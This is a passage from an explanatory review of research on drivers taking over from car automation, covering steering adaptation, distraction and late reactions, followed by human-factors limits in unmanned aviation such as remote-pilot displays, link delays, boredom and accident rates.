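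The torque experiment is weaker evidence of how well drivers cope with heavy steering in general, because the force only doubled, while the ratio changed by a factor of 7.5. The ratio experiment also changed the feel of the wheel. The experimenters kept the resistance constant for a given angle of the road wheels, so at 2:1 each degree of steering-wheel movement met 7.5 times as much resistance as before. This stiffness may have caused some of the ratio group's difficulty. The torque result makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the torque experiment tested a much smaller increase.

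Two simulator studies by Pick and Cole, which Russell cites, are consistent with the Stanford results. Their drivers followed a path equally well when the steering torque changed, but less well when the steering ratio changed. Pick and Cole concluded that drivers base their steering on how the car responds to the steering wheel's angle, not to the force they apply.

### Reversed steering and simulated ice

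Russell's reversed-steering experiment kept the steering ratio at 15:1, but turning the wheel left sent the car to the right. The experimenters again explained the change beforehand. Russell analysed eleven drivers and excluded a twelfth, who repeatedly steered into the wrong gate.

The drivers differed widely. One drove such consistent paths that an onlooker would not have noticed any change. Two drove off the course on the first reversed trial, two more hit cones on at least one trial, and five steered into the wrong gate once. Reversals, steering speed and yaw jerk rose significantly on the first reversed trial and then fell, while the timing of the steering peak varied erratically from trial to trial. None of the measures showed a significant aftereffect.

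Some drivers said afterwards that they had repeated phrases such as "steer left to turn right" to themselves. Russell suspects that they combined a conscious strategy with adaptation, and that the two interfered with each other. The lack of an aftereffect is consistent with drivers relying heavily on strategy, which people can drop at will.

The results for reversed steering also show that the four measures are a poor guide to danger. Reversals and yaw jerk rose less than at 2:1, yet four of the eleven drivers hit cones or left the course. Russell's thesis records no failed lane change among the ten drivers with the sensitive wheel, and the representative driver's paths looked much the same throughout. The thesis supports Harbott's mention of "compromised performance" in the R&D World account as a description of steering smoothness, but it gives no sign that these drivers failed at the task.

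In the ice experiment, X1 steered its front and rear wheels together to imitate a road with a friction coefficient of 0.15, compared with about 0.9 for the dry car park. The experimenters told the fourteen drivers only that the handling would change in some way. Russell found that the results depended on driving style, and divided the drivers by the highest sideways acceleration they reached in the four normal trials.

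Nine drivers had exceeded an acceleration of 2.1 m/s², a quarter of what the tyres could provide on the dry surface. On the simulated ice, their steering speed and yaw jerk rose, and their steering peaked later. By the tenth icy trial, their steering speed no longer differed significantly from its earlier level, but the car's motion was still jerkier than before. The five gentler drivers showed no significant change on any measure. They steered so smoothly that they seldom reached the limits of the simulated grip, so they experienced little of the change.

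Five drivers are too few to show that gentle steering avoids the problem altogether, and Russell admits that the dividing line between the two groups was somewhat arbitrary. The groups' responses to the ice differed significantly in yaw jerk (p = 0.013) but not in steering speed (p = 0.075). The physics nevertheless supports the idea, because a car on ice behaves much like a car on a dry road until the tyres approach their limit of grip. A driver who takes over on a slippery road may therefore have less to relearn if they steer gently. Gentle steering does not avoid the problem when the steering ratio changes, because that alters the effect of every movement of the wheel.

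### From altered steering to a real handover

Russell applies the ratio result to a driver who last steered in a city and has to take over on the motorway, and expects the driver to need several steering movements to adapt. Until then, the driver may keep the car on the road but be less able to respond to anything unexpected.

The experiment supports the first part of this argument well. A large change in steering response between two periods of manual control disturbed the drivers' steering, and practice reduced the disturbance. Automation was probably not essential to the effect, since someone who switched to another car with a 2:1 ratio would presumably have had the same trouble. The experiment did not test this, because all the drivers rode back to the start with the car steering and no comparison group waited without automation. In Russell's example, automation matters because it lets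 the car's speed change greatly while the driver is not steering.

The car travelled at 8 m/s in every lane change, and a change in steering ratio simulated a rise in speed. Most cars understeer, so their response would change less in most handovers than it did in the experiment. McRuer and colleagues, whose work Russell cites, found that drivers could hold a straight lane equally well with ratios from 9:1 to 25:1. That 2.8-fold difference is about the same as the rise in yaw-rate gain between 40 and 110 km/h in a car without understeer. This suggests that drivers can cope with a realistic change, but McRuer and colleagues averaged several minutes of driving at each ratio, which could hide poor control at the start.

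Real motorway speed would also leave less time for corrections. In one of Pick and Cole's simulator studies, the car travelled at 38.9 m/s (140 km/h) and drivers had just over a second for each half of a double lane change, compared with 2.8 seconds for a single lane change in the Stanford experiment. Pick and Cole found that ratio changes had a larger effect on how much the car's path varied than Russell did. Russell attributes this partly to the higher speed and partly to Pick and Cole's instructions to follow the centre line closely, whereas the Stanford drivers could choose when to change lane.

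The 2:1 ratio was also unfamiliar, whereas drivers already know how a car steers on a motorway. When the familiar 15:1 ratio was restored, three of the four measures were normal on the first trial, so drivers seem to have recovered the old way of steering much faster than they learned the new one. This is the experiment's best evidence that an ordinary handover might cause little trouble. However, these drivers went from a sensitive wheel to a less sensitive one, so their likely mistake was to turn it too little. A driver who takes over at a higher speed and tries to correct the car's lane position is more likely to turn the wheel too far, as the drivers did on trial 5.

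It is uncertain how long drivers would take to adjust on a real road. Russell writes of "several seconds", but the ten altered trials contained about 140 seconds of steering, spread over half an hour. Each measure gives one value per trial, so the published curves do not show how steering improved from second to second. Drivers might learn faster when driving continuously, because they would not have breaks of nearly three minutes in which to forget. On the other hand, the Stanford drivers could get the feel of the altered wheel on the straight, as the car gathered speed, before they had to change lane, whereas a driver on a motorway may need to steer correctly from the first movement.

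The warning was not enough to prevent the disturbance in the ratio experiment. The experiment cannot show how much the warning helped, because every driver in the ratio group received one. The drivers knew the wheel would be very sensitive but had not felt it. An exact description, or a few seconds of practice at low speed, might have helped them more. Russell proposes a separate test of how far conscious strategy can reduce the effect.

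The prediction that drivers would respond poorly to an unexpected event is the least secure part of the argument. The course had no traffic, and the experimenters staged no hazards. If the car left a defined area, its brakes came on automatically. The drivers were also alert, since they had been working the pedals and each trial started from a standstill. A driver who is busy correcting the steering may well notice a braking lorry later than usual, but the experiments did not test this.

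Russell proposes a more realistic experiment in which the car drives itself round a course and hands over control while moving. The researchers would measure distraction and situation awareness as well as steering. This would still test only one kind of handover, and Harbott says in the Stanford Bio-X account that anyone who designs a handover method will need detailed research on that method.

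## How much of a poor takeover is movement, and how much is attention?

The Stanford drivers were alert and knew that the steering would change, so their trouble with the sensitive wheel was mostly with movement. A driver who looks up from a film on the motorway may also see the hazard late, misread the traffic, or not expect to have to act at all. Any of these can cause a late, jerky swerve, which looks much like the steering of someone who has mispredicted what the wheel will do.

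### The stages of a takeover

A driver has to notice the need to act, look at the road, understand the traffic, get hands and feet into position, and make a first steering or pedal input. Control becomes stable some time later. Researchers time different parts of this sequence, so their figures cannot be added together to give one total.

Drivers under no time pressure vary widely in how quickly they take over. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeover requests came with no time limit. Drivers who were busy with another task took between 1.97 and 25.75 seconds to resume control. The task slowed their takeovers but did not significantly increase their corrective steering, so drivers with enough time may be able to recover from distraction before they steer. However, Eriksson and Stanton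 did not include a comparison with people driving manually throughout, so drivers may have steered worse than usual both with and without the task.

Drivers don't have time for such delays in an emergency. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements, arm muscles and steering of 15 people in a driving simulator. The participants were playing games, chatting or watching videos when a beep signalled them to take over. The car was travelling at 60, 80 or 100 km/h towards an obstacle four to six seconds away (the paper gives inconsistent values). The drivers hardly steered for about the first second. They overshot between two and six seconds, and their steering settled after six seconds.

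These drivers first turned the wheel about 0.5 to 1.3 seconds after the beep, while they were still checking the mirrors and the road. Novices began steering 2.5 to 3.5 seconds before their gaze settled on the road ahead, and skilled drivers 1 to 1.5 seconds before. Their early steering was therefore based on incomplete information about the traffic.

When the automation fails without a signal, the driver also has to detect the failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested drivers' responses to failures of different severity in a simulator. According to the paper's fitted equation, drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond when the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds, and about 5.8 seconds when it drifted more slowly and would have left the road in 9.6 seconds.

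The longest times are for regaining stable control. In an experiment by Merat and colleagues, which Madigan and colleagues cite, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in the lane after the automation handed over control.

| Part of the takeover | Source | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a silent failure, fast drift | Mole and colleagues | about 1.1 s | 33 m |
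| Response to a silent failure, slow drift | Mole and colleagues | about 5.8 s | 174 m |
| First steering after an emergency signal | Zhang and colleagues | 0.5–1.3 s | 15–39 m |
| Gaze settles on the road ahead | Zhang and colleagues | up to 6 s | up to 180 m |
| Control resumed by a busy driver, no time limit | Eriksson and Stanton | 1.97–25.75 s | 59–773 m |
| Steering settles after an emergency | Zhang and colleagues | about 6 s | 180 m |
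| Position in the lane steadies | Merat and colleagues | 35–40 s | 1,050–1,200 m |

The experiments ran at different speeds, so the distances only put the times on a common scale. The table does not show why control takes so long to stabilize after the first steering input. The driver may be relearning how to steer or still working out what the traffic is doing.

### Unsteady steering without an emergency

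If inattention and hurry were the only causes of poor takeovers, drivers who chose when to take over should steer normally. Madigan and colleagues tested this with 29 drivers on a simulated motorway. In each drive, the participants overtook a slower car 12 times. They steered by hand throughout one drive. In another, partial automation drove at about 70 mph until they took control to overtake. The overtaking lane was always empty.

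The drivers still steered less smoothly after automation. Their peak sideways acceleration averaged 0.88 m/s², compared with 0.73 m/s² in the manual drive, and both their speed and their position in the lane varied more. The difference in sideways acceleration was largest as they pulled out, soon after taking over, and smaller when they moved back in. It also shrank after about the sixth overtaking manoeuvre but did not disappear.

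Unsteady steering that improves with practice is consistent with motor adaptation but does not prove it. These drivers took over at roughly the speed at which they drove manually, so the car responded to the wheel much as before and they had little to relearn. The method of taking over may explain part of the result. Most drivers switched the automation off by turning the wheel more than two degrees, which could start the lane change with a jerk. Drivers also had to find the right pressure on the accelerator. They signalled about a second later than in the manual drive (after 7.1 seconds rather than 6.0). Madigan and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra second to take in the situation, but that it was not enough.

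Mole and colleagues controlled attention more tightly in their 2019 experiment. Two tones, two seconds apart, announced every takeover, and drivers had to look at set points on the road. The drivers saw a false visual speed only during automation, and their steering after takeover did not reflect it. Where they looked made little difference to how the false speed affected them, so wandering gaze is unlikely to explain the result. Mole and colleagues expect steering to be unstable after a real change of speed, but that remains a prediction.

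The overshoot that Zhang and colleagues observed is harder to interpret. Their drivers had to swerve round an obstacle four to six seconds away, so even a perfect driver would have turned the wheel sharply one way and back during the "overshoot" stage. A manual drive past the same obstacle would show how much of the movement was excessive, but the paper describes no such comparison. All the drivers were also doing something else when the beep sounded, so the experiment cannot show how much of the overshoot came from unfamiliar steering and how much from distraction.

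Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly opposing arm muscles tensed together, which stiffens the arm. This tension rose after the takeover, fluctuated and then levelled off, after 5.8 to 7.2 seconds in skilled drivers and 9.3 to 10.8 seconds in novices. The recovery time depended mainly on experience and showed no clear relation to speed. If the drivers had been relearning how the wheel behaves at speed, one might expect recovery to take longer at 100 km/h than at 60 km/h. The results fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the novices were tense and corrected too much. However, the comparison is rough because it included only four novices and five skilled drivers.

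Zhang and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the recovering driver, which reproduced the cars' movements with an average accuracy of 88.57 per cent. They supplied the model with the drivers' own recovery times and arm properties, so the good fit shows that the model can describe such takeovers, but not what caused the unsteady steering.

### How delay and distraction change steering

The silent-failure experiment came closer to isolating attention. Twenty people supervised a simulated car as it drove round bends at 8 m/s (29 km/h). During each trial, the automation began to steer slightly wrong, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. Participants pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over, then steered back. In half of the trials, they also listened to a stream of letters and pressed a button when they heard certain ones. They could keep their eyes on the road during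 this task, and the car responded to the wheel in the same way throughout, so any difference between the two sets of trials came from the extra mental load.

Mole and colleagues measured how much time remained, at the moment of takeover, before the car would cross the edge of the road. Listening for letters reduced this margin by about a tenth of a second. Even when the margin was the same, it also made drivers turn the wheel about 12 per cent less in their first correction. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of 3 to 20 per cent, but it suggests that mental load alone can change the size of a steering movement.

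Delay changes it far more. In the same experiment, the largest angle to which drivers turned the wheel in their first correction followed an approximate power law:

largest wheel angle ≈ 36° × T^(−0.85)

A typical driver with two seconds left turned the wheel about 20 degrees, and one with a single second left turned it about 36 degrees. A driver who reacts a second late may therefore steer nearly twice as hard, even while predicting the car's response correctly. For this reason, Mole and colleagues question an earlier result in which drivers who had been watching film clips turned the wheel about 15 per cent further after a silent failure. Those drivers had also reacted more slowly, and the delay alone might have forced them to steer harder.

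Where drivers look can also affect how smoothly they steer. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers looked at the road close to the car just after the takeover, then gradually looked further ahead. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, by Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), cites earlier work in which looking closer made steering more precise but less smooth. Jerky steering in the first seconds could therefore come from watching the road just in front of the car. The 2019 experiment by Mole and colleagues gives this some support, because drivers made to look only three metres ahead seemed to run wider on the bends.

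In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the first seconds of a takeover with a model that included no motor adaptation. They recorded 1,312 takeovers by 41 people aged 20 to 35, in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit. The car approached roadworks at 100 km/h, and the driver had four to ten seconds' warning. Before the takeover, the driver had been watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book, depending on the block of trials.

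The model by Sun and colleagues simulates a driver who misjudges the distance to other vehicles, is especially averse to objects that loom up quickly, and acts after a delay. The software estimates the size of each of these three limitations from the last half-second of real driving, updates the estimates continuously, and forecasts the next three seconds.

These forecasts were tested on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, about 57 per cent of all the collisions. That implies roughly 350 collisions in the 1,312 takeovers, or more than a quarter. The model predicted 89.5 per cent of the 200 collisions at least half a second ahead and 58.5 per cent at least two seconds ahead. A version without the human limitations predicted 41.5 per cent at least half a second ahead and none at least two seconds ahead. Because the test included only collisions, it does not measure the rate of false alarms.

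The results suggest that misjudged distances, sensitivity to looming objects and slow reactions largely predict a failed takeover. They do not rule out that drivers' faulty predictions about the wheel also contribute. The software adjusts its estimates to fit whatever the driver does, so a driver who turned the wheel too far and corrected late might appear to have a longer delay.

Sun and colleagues checked their estimates against eye-tracking data. When the model's estimates showed unusually poor judgement of distance, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal at some point in the same period. But much of this agreement could be due to chance, because one of their criteria alone classed about 35 per cent of the recording as abnormal, and any overlap counted as a match. About half of the periods of abnormal gaze matched no abnormality in the model's estimates.

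### Drivers who act late or not at all

Drivers in the silent-failure experiment left the road only nine times, or in 0.25 per cent of trials. They had good reason to be ready, because each completed 192 trials and the steering developed an error in every one, although some errors were negligible. Mole and colleagues therefore asked what would happen to a driver who was not expecting a failure.

Their example is a car that stops following a bend and carries straight on. After it has travelled s metres, it has strayed about s²/(2R) from its proper path, where R is the radius of the bend. Setting this equal to d, the distance from the middle of the lane to its edge, gives

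s = √(2Rd)

If a car in the middle of a lane 3.65 metres wide goes straight on where the road bends, the middle of the car crosses the lane edge after 85 metres on a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres, and after 43 metres on a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres. These distances are the same at any speed. The car covers them in about 2.7 seconds at 70 mph on the motorway and 1.6 seconds at 60 mph on the rural road.

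For a failure that leaves the driver two seconds, Mole and colleagues predict that a driver who expects it would leave the lane 1.3 per cent of the time, or 4.4 per cent with the listening task. They cite a meta-analysis of announced takeovers by a different Zhang and colleagues, which estimates that drivers who have never experienced a takeover respond about a second later than those who have. When they add a second to the delay, the model predicts that more than 75 per cent of failures on the example bends would take the car out of its lane.

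By this estimate, surprise matters far more than the listening task. However, the estimate is extrapolated from slow driving on tight bends, and surprise might add less than a second when the danger is obvious. Mole and colleagues still regard their basic predictions as a best case, because their drivers had no traffic to deal with and few visual distractions.

A rough calculation compares this delay with a steering error. At 30 m/s on the motorway bend, the fitted equation gives an average response time of about 1.5 seconds, during which the car strays half a metre. After another second it has strayed 1.4 metres, and its middle is only 0.4 metres from the edge.

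If the driver reacts on time but turns the wheel as if still travelling at 40 km/h, the understeering car from the earlier example would, at motorway speed, accelerate sideways about 3.6 times as much as the driver intended. If the driver wanted 0.5 m/s² and took a second to correct the mistake, the car would move 0.9 metres sideways in that second instead of 0.25. The error of 0.65 metres is not much smaller than the 0.9 metres lost through a one-second delay.

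In principle, then, a steering error could matter as much as surprise. But the calculation assumes that the driver remembers nothing about steering at motorway speed and makes no correction for a second, and neither is likely in an experienced driver. The extra second for surprise, by contrast, is an average estimated from many experiments. A driver who reacts late is also still heading off the road, while one who has turned too far is moving back across the lane.

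Drivers under automation may also wait too long when they can see a hazard developing. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with partial automation that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, by day and after dark. They met pedestrians walking towards the road and oncoming cars about to turn across their path. Half of these became real hazards, and the rest stopped in time. The experimenters had told the drivers that the automation could not detect hazards.

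When driving manually, most drivers acted before the possible hazard became a real one, but under automation they tended to act afterwards. One pedestrian stepped out when the car was two seconds away (27 metres at 30 mph), so waiting could leave little room to stop.

Inattention may not explain these late responses. Lee and colleagues asked the drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible. A manual driver can ease off the accelerator as a precaution, but a driver using automation has to decide to switch it off, and may see the pedestrian in good time but wait to find out whether switching it off is necessary. Drivers also noticed hazards later at night than during the day, yet their response times did not differ significantly.

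Having the hands off the wheel may add its own delay to a takeover. Lee and colleagues cite work by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. Moving the hands back takes time, and a driver holding the wheel may also feel it turn the wrong way.

Watching the road does not guarantee a good takeover either. In the 2021 gaze experiment, Mole and colleagues had people alternate between steering a simulated car and letting it steer itself, with their hands on the wheel and ready to take over. On average they looked at a point 2.0 seconds ahead when steering and about 2.2 seconds ahead under automation. In both cases their eyes followed one point on the road for a moment and then jumped to another further on. The scene contained little except the road, so drivers in traffic might let their eyes wander more. Still, people who are not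 steering can evidently watch the road much as a driver does, and the 2019 experiment suggests that watching alone does not prepare their steering for a new speed. Sun and colleagues add that keeping eyes on the road and hands on the wheel is only weakly related to a safe takeover.

Crashes on public roads show that the danger extends beyond simulators. Sun and colleagues cite public reports of thousands of crashes involving Level 2 systems in recent years. Mole and colleagues use a 2016 crash, in which a Tesla did not identify a truck, as an example of automation that fails without detecting its own failure.

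Investigators cannot use crash counts alone to divide the blame between attention and movement. They would need to know when the driver first steered or braked, how far the driver turned the wheel, and at what speed the driver had last driven manually. A driver who did nothing before the impact made no steering error. Having to relearn how the car steers could have contributed only if the driver acted in time and then lost control, and even then panic or a slippery road might be to blame.

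### Separating the two causes

Relearning should cause errors only when the car's response has changed, but it should affect even attentive drivers. Distraction should make drivers act late and steer worse even when the car responds exactly as before.

A good experiment would therefore vary both whether the car's response changes and whether the driver is distracted, and test all four combinations. It would also include people who experience the same change in response while driving manually, to show what the automation itself contributes. Each existing experiment covers only part of this design.

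| Experiment | Did the car's response to the wheel change? | Did attention vary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, steering ratio | Yes, greatly | No, all drivers were alert | Many extra corrections, which faded |
| Mole and colleagues, silent failures | No | Yes, through a listening task | Later takeovers and smaller first corrections |
| Madigan and colleagues | Hardly | Only as a result of automation | Sharper lane changes, which became smoother |
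| Zhang and colleagues | Not tested separately | No, all drivers were distracted | Unsteady steering for about six seconds |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Yes, through different tasks | Many collisions, mostly predictable without motor adaptation |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Only as a result of automation and darkness | Later responses under automation |

None of these experiments varied both the car's response and the driver's attention. The Stanford researchers changed the response while their drivers stayed alert, and Mole and colleagues changed the mental load while the response stayed the same. Comparing their results directly would not show which effect is larger, because the cars, speeds, manoeuvres and measurements all differed.

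This evidence supports late action and surprise more strongly than motor relearning as causes of dangerous takeovers in ordinary cars. Drivers act late and steer unsteadily even when the car's response has barely changed, and a one-second delay can be enough to take a car out of its lane. Motor relearning has been clearly demonstrated, but only after a change in steering much larger than most motorway handovers would bring. How much it contributes when the change is realistic is still unknown.

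Distraction and a change in the steering could be worse together than either is alone, because a distracted driver is less able to compensate deliberately for the change. Motorway takeovers often involve both, but an experiment that varied only one would miss this combined effect.

All the experiments in the table except Stanford's took place in simulators, and none was repeated on a public road. The silent-failure experiment used a simulator that made no vehicle sounds and did not move, so drivers could not feel the car begin to drift. Mole and colleagues point out that the lack of sound and motion may have slowed drivers' reactions, while the repeated failures and empty road probably made them faster.

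A stationary simulator is a particular drawback for studying motor relearning, because drivers can't feel the car move. Russell proposes a more realistic test in which drivers take over control of a moving car. This could help separate the effects of motor relearning from those of inattention if the automated car also changed speed by a realistic amount and only some of the drivers were distracted.

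## Why might human-system integration limit unmanned aviation more than technology does?

Surprise and late reactions seem to disrupt more car takeovers than faulty steering does, and remote pilots are vulnerable to the same problems. They seldom fly by hand, spend most of a long flight supervising an autopilot, and have to notice from screens when something goes wrong. Many control stations equip them poorly for this work, which is the starting point for the claim that human-system integration limits unmanned aviation more than technology does.

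Several specialists support parts of the argument, though none of the statements cited here ranks integration above technology. Tvaryanas called human information processing the main limiting factor, but only in comparison with bodily hazards such as lack of oxygen. Endsley told the National Academies workshop in 2018 that human factors were a significant source of mishaps. In a session recorded in the National Academies' *Knowledge Gaps* (2018), Cummings said the biggest gap in knowledge was what operators need to be taught. She complained that the US Air Force trained remote pilots like any other pilots, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified commercial operators with a test of general piloting that had nothing to do with unmanned aircraft. In *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility*, Kaliardos, Holbrook and Hobbs (2024)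 expect people to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, even if their roles change greatly.

Unmanned aircraft can already follow a planned route when nothing goes wrong. People are there mainly to handle events that the designers did not foresee. When one occurs, the operators have poorer information than a pilot on board would, little recent practice and often an awkward control station. Better engines and sensors make such events rarer but do not help people handle them, and each new automatic function gives the crew something else to monitor. If this argument is right, unmanned flight can become safe and routine only as fast as human-system integration improves.

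### Missing senses

A pilot on board can hear hail on the fuselage, smell smoke, feel turbulence and see ice forming on the windscreen. A remote pilot has to learn of all this from displays, if at all. Hobbs reports that one aircraft's throttle stuck, so it kept climbing when it should have levelled off. A pilot on board would have felt the climb continue. The remote pilot had only delayed digital readings, and realised what was happening when the aircraft was 300 feet too high. Another remote pilot was apparently unaware that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed.

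How much pilots depend on these cues is uncertain. According to Kaliardos and colleagues, aviation rules specify some of what a pilot must be able to see, such as runway lights, but largely leave out cues from hearing, balance and touch because every cockpit provided them. Control station designers therefore have no complete list of what the displays must replace. Kaliardos and colleagues also say the effect on safety remains unclear.

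Seeing the aircraft directly may not be enough either. Kim Cardosi of the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, told the National Academies workshop about a study in which people had to fly a small drone to a given altitude and take a photograph. Some stopped too low and others went far too high.

Distance from the aircraft handicaps a remote pilot, but how much depends heavily on the control station. Good displays can make up for part of the loss. Endsley cited research showing that extra cameras and a wider field of view improved the operation of unmanned aircraft. Hobbs thinks a remote pilot with a well-designed display would almost certainly be more aware of other traffic than a conventional pilot who relies on looking out of the window.

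### Delays and interruptions

Automation on the aircraft removes most of the need to fly by hand over a delayed link, but it doesn't help pilots talk to air traffic control over one. Remote pilots usually speak to controllers through a radio on the aircraft, so their words travel over the same link as their commands. One pilot told researchers that in busy airspace, someone else had sometimes started talking by the time the satellite relayed the pilot's transmission. Delays of 250 milliseconds each way can disrupt a telephone call, and FAA policy requires the average delay between pilots and controllers to be shorter than that. In a simulation by Vu and colleagues, which Hobbs cites, delays of 1.5 and 5 seconds made people talk over each other about equally often, so it is unclear how short a delay remote pilots need.

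The crew must also plan for a lost link, which conventional pilots do not have to do. Any command may be the last to arrive for some time, so a brief turn towards high ground can become dangerous if the link fails before the pilot turns back. The crew must also keep the lost-link procedure up to date, sometimes every ten minutes. In one of Hobbs's cases, a crew did not update a procedure that had been valid at take-off. Later in the flight, it would have sent the aircraft into terrain if the link had failed, but the relief crew noticed in time. In another case, short interruptions kept making the aircraft turn for home, which wasted fuel. The pilot lengthened the timer that triggers the procedure until it nearly matched the length of the mission, which removed the procedure's protection for most of the flight.

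Losing the link to an unmanned aircraft can also cut off radio contact with air traffic control. One crew lost the link and only then realized they didn't have air traffic control's telephone number, which took them a few minutes to find. The link failure was technical, but listing the number on the checklist would have prevented the delay.

### Control stations without cockpit standards

Designers of conventional cockpits learned from decades of accidents to standardize the arrangement of the main flight instruments and to use controls that pilots can tell apart by touch. Hobbs writes that control stations for unmanned aircraft rarely meet aviation standards and often consist of ordinary monitors, keyboards and pull-down menus. Controllers routinely ask pilots to make their aircraft stand out on the radar screen. This took the pilot of NASA's Ikhana seven steps with a trackball, while a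 conventional pilot does it in one.

Other weaknesses are more dangerous. A pilot hurrying to lower the landing gear shut down the engine by mistake because the two switches were next to each other. The first loss of a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance aircraft, followed a flight-termination command sent in error. Hobbs also lists pop-up windows that can hide critical displays, alarm tones with several meanings, and pitch and roll displayed only as numbers. One pilot wrote the numbers down to see which way they were moving, which added to the workload.

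These cases show how a poor layout can cause an error, but not how often it does. Many come from focus groups in which Hobbs, Cardoza and Null asked pilots to recall a hazardous event or a mistake, so the discussions left out uneventful flights.

Cooke and colleagues blame such problems on the armed forces' haste in putting experimental aircraft into service. Kaliardos offered a milder explanation in a session recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018). In his view, the designers of many unmanned aircraft had worked from different assumptions rather than designed badly, and had not expected the aircraft to operate under the rules for manned aircraft. Kaliardos and colleagues write that many accidents and incidents might not have happened if designers had followed existing human-factors guidance for conventional aircraft.

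This is good evidence that neglecting human-system integration caused avoidable accidents. It is weaker evidence that integration will keep limiting unmanned aviation, because manufacturers can apply existing guidance much faster than they can develop a new sensor or engine.

### Boredom and reliable automation

Thompson and colleagues, whose work Hobbs cites, found high levels of boredom, low mood and chronic fatigue among US Air Force pilots of the Predator, a long-endurance surveillance and attack aircraft. They blamed the control station environment for much of the boredom. Measures to prevent distraction, such as banning visitors or removing windows, could make the boredom worse. Hobbs suggests letting pilots work standing up, or using devices that check whether they are alert, like those in some locomotives.

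Endsley argues that more reliable automation leaves its supervisors less aware. This applies even to supervisors who are alert, though boredom also makes people miss things. It probably happens because automation that almost never needs help gives supervisors little reason to check it. Nearly every check finds nothing, so their attention drifts to other work and they lose the familiarity with the aircraft's state that regular checking would give them. When the automation finally reaches its limit, they have to work out what is happening before deciding what to do.

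Pilots also get less practice. Kathy Abbott of the FAA told the session on knowledge gaps that pilots who rarely fly by hand can lose both the movements and the knowledge they need for it. She added that automated systems can reduce the workload in normal operation but increase it when the situation becomes demanding. In another session, she recommended studying the US Navy's littoral combat ships, which the Navy had tried to make more autonomous. The ships needed more staff than planned, and more senior staff.

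Endsley's argument does not imply that more reliable automation makes flying more dangerous overall. The accident rate depends on two quantities:

accident rate = f × m

Here f is how often the automation needs rescuing, and m is the share of those occasions on which the supervisor fails. If the automation needs rescuing once in 100 hours and the supervisor fails 10 per cent of the time, there will be one accident per 1,000 hours. These values and the next ones are illustrative.

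| Automation needs help | Supervisor fails | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 10% | One in 1,000 hours |
| Once in 500 hours | 60% | One in about 830 hours |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 50% | One in 20,000 hours |

In the second row, the automation is five times as reliable as in the first, yet accidents are slightly more frequent because the supervisor has become much worse at taking over when it fails. In the third, the supervisor still fails half the time, but accidents are 20 times rarer than in the first row. A supervisor's failure rate of 10 per cent can rise at most tenfold, so improving the automation's reliability more than tenfold reduces accidents even if the supervisor always fails.

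The loss of awareness is therefore most harmful when the automation is reliable enough to make its supervisor less attentive, but the supervisor still has to take over fairly often. The calculation also treats every failure as equally serious, but the failures that remain may be the hardest to handle, since engineers tend to fix the easy ones first.

### What the accident record can prove

Unmanned aircraft have had far more accidents per flying hour than conventional ones. The figures come from Hobbs, except for the last row, which Endsley presented at the workshop.

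| Aircraft and period | Unmanned, per 100,000 hours | Conventional, per 100,000 hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some types, early 2000s | Not given | Not given (general aviation) | 30 to 300 |
| US Customs and Border Protection MQ-9, 2006–2010 | 53 | Not given | Not given |
| US Army, reported in 2013 | 49.3 | 4.4 | About 11 |
| US Air Force MQ-9, aircraft destroyed, 2015 | 4.0 | 0.41 | About 10 |
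| US Air Force mishaps, presented in 2018 | Not given | Not given | 6 |

The rows use different definitions of an accident, so they do not show a trend. The Army believed its units had under-reported unmanned aircraft accidents, and the Customs figure is based on few flying hours. Counts of destroyed aircraft are more reliable because those losses are hard to overlook.

A high accident rate could result from poor integration, poor technology or both. In the main attempt to sort out the causes, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) reviewed 221 mishaps to US military unmanned aircraft between 1994 and 2003 and found human factors in 133 of them, or 60.2 per cent. The trade publication DroneLife (2026) concluded from this figure that the aircraft was not the weakest link in unmanned aviation.

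Finding human factors in 133 of 221 mishaps doesn't show that human-system integration limits unmanned aviation more than technology does, because one mishap can have several causes. If an engine fails and the crew then mishandles the descent, the mishap involves both a technical failure and human factors. Equipment may have failed in many of the 133 mishaps as well as in the other 88, so technical failures could have been present in more mishaps than human factors were.

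"Human factors" also covers more than pilot error. The review used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which includes supervision and how the organisation is run as well as the crew's actions. This breadth suits the claim about integration, which concerns training and staffing as much as displays. But a mishap can also be counted because a pilot broke a rule, and that does not necessarily mean integration was poor.

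Human factors are also the most common cause of accidents in modern conventional aircraft, so their majority share of accidents is not unique to unmanned aircraft. Unmanned aircraft differ in their accident rate, which the share of accidents caused by human factors cannot explain.

If the 60.2 per cent share had applied to the Air Force's MQ-9s in 2015, preventing every loss that involved human factors would have reduced the loss rate from 4.0 to about 1.6 per 100,000 hours, still nearly four times the rate for the Air Force's manned aircraft. Preventing only the other losses would have left a rate of 2.4, almost six times the manned rate. By this estimate, better integration could have prevented more losses than better hardware alone, but neither would have brought the rate down to that of manned aircraft. The estimate is rough because the share comes from older aircraft and from mishaps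 of varying severity. It also assumes that better integration could prevent every loss that involved human factors, which favours the claim that integration is the greater limit.

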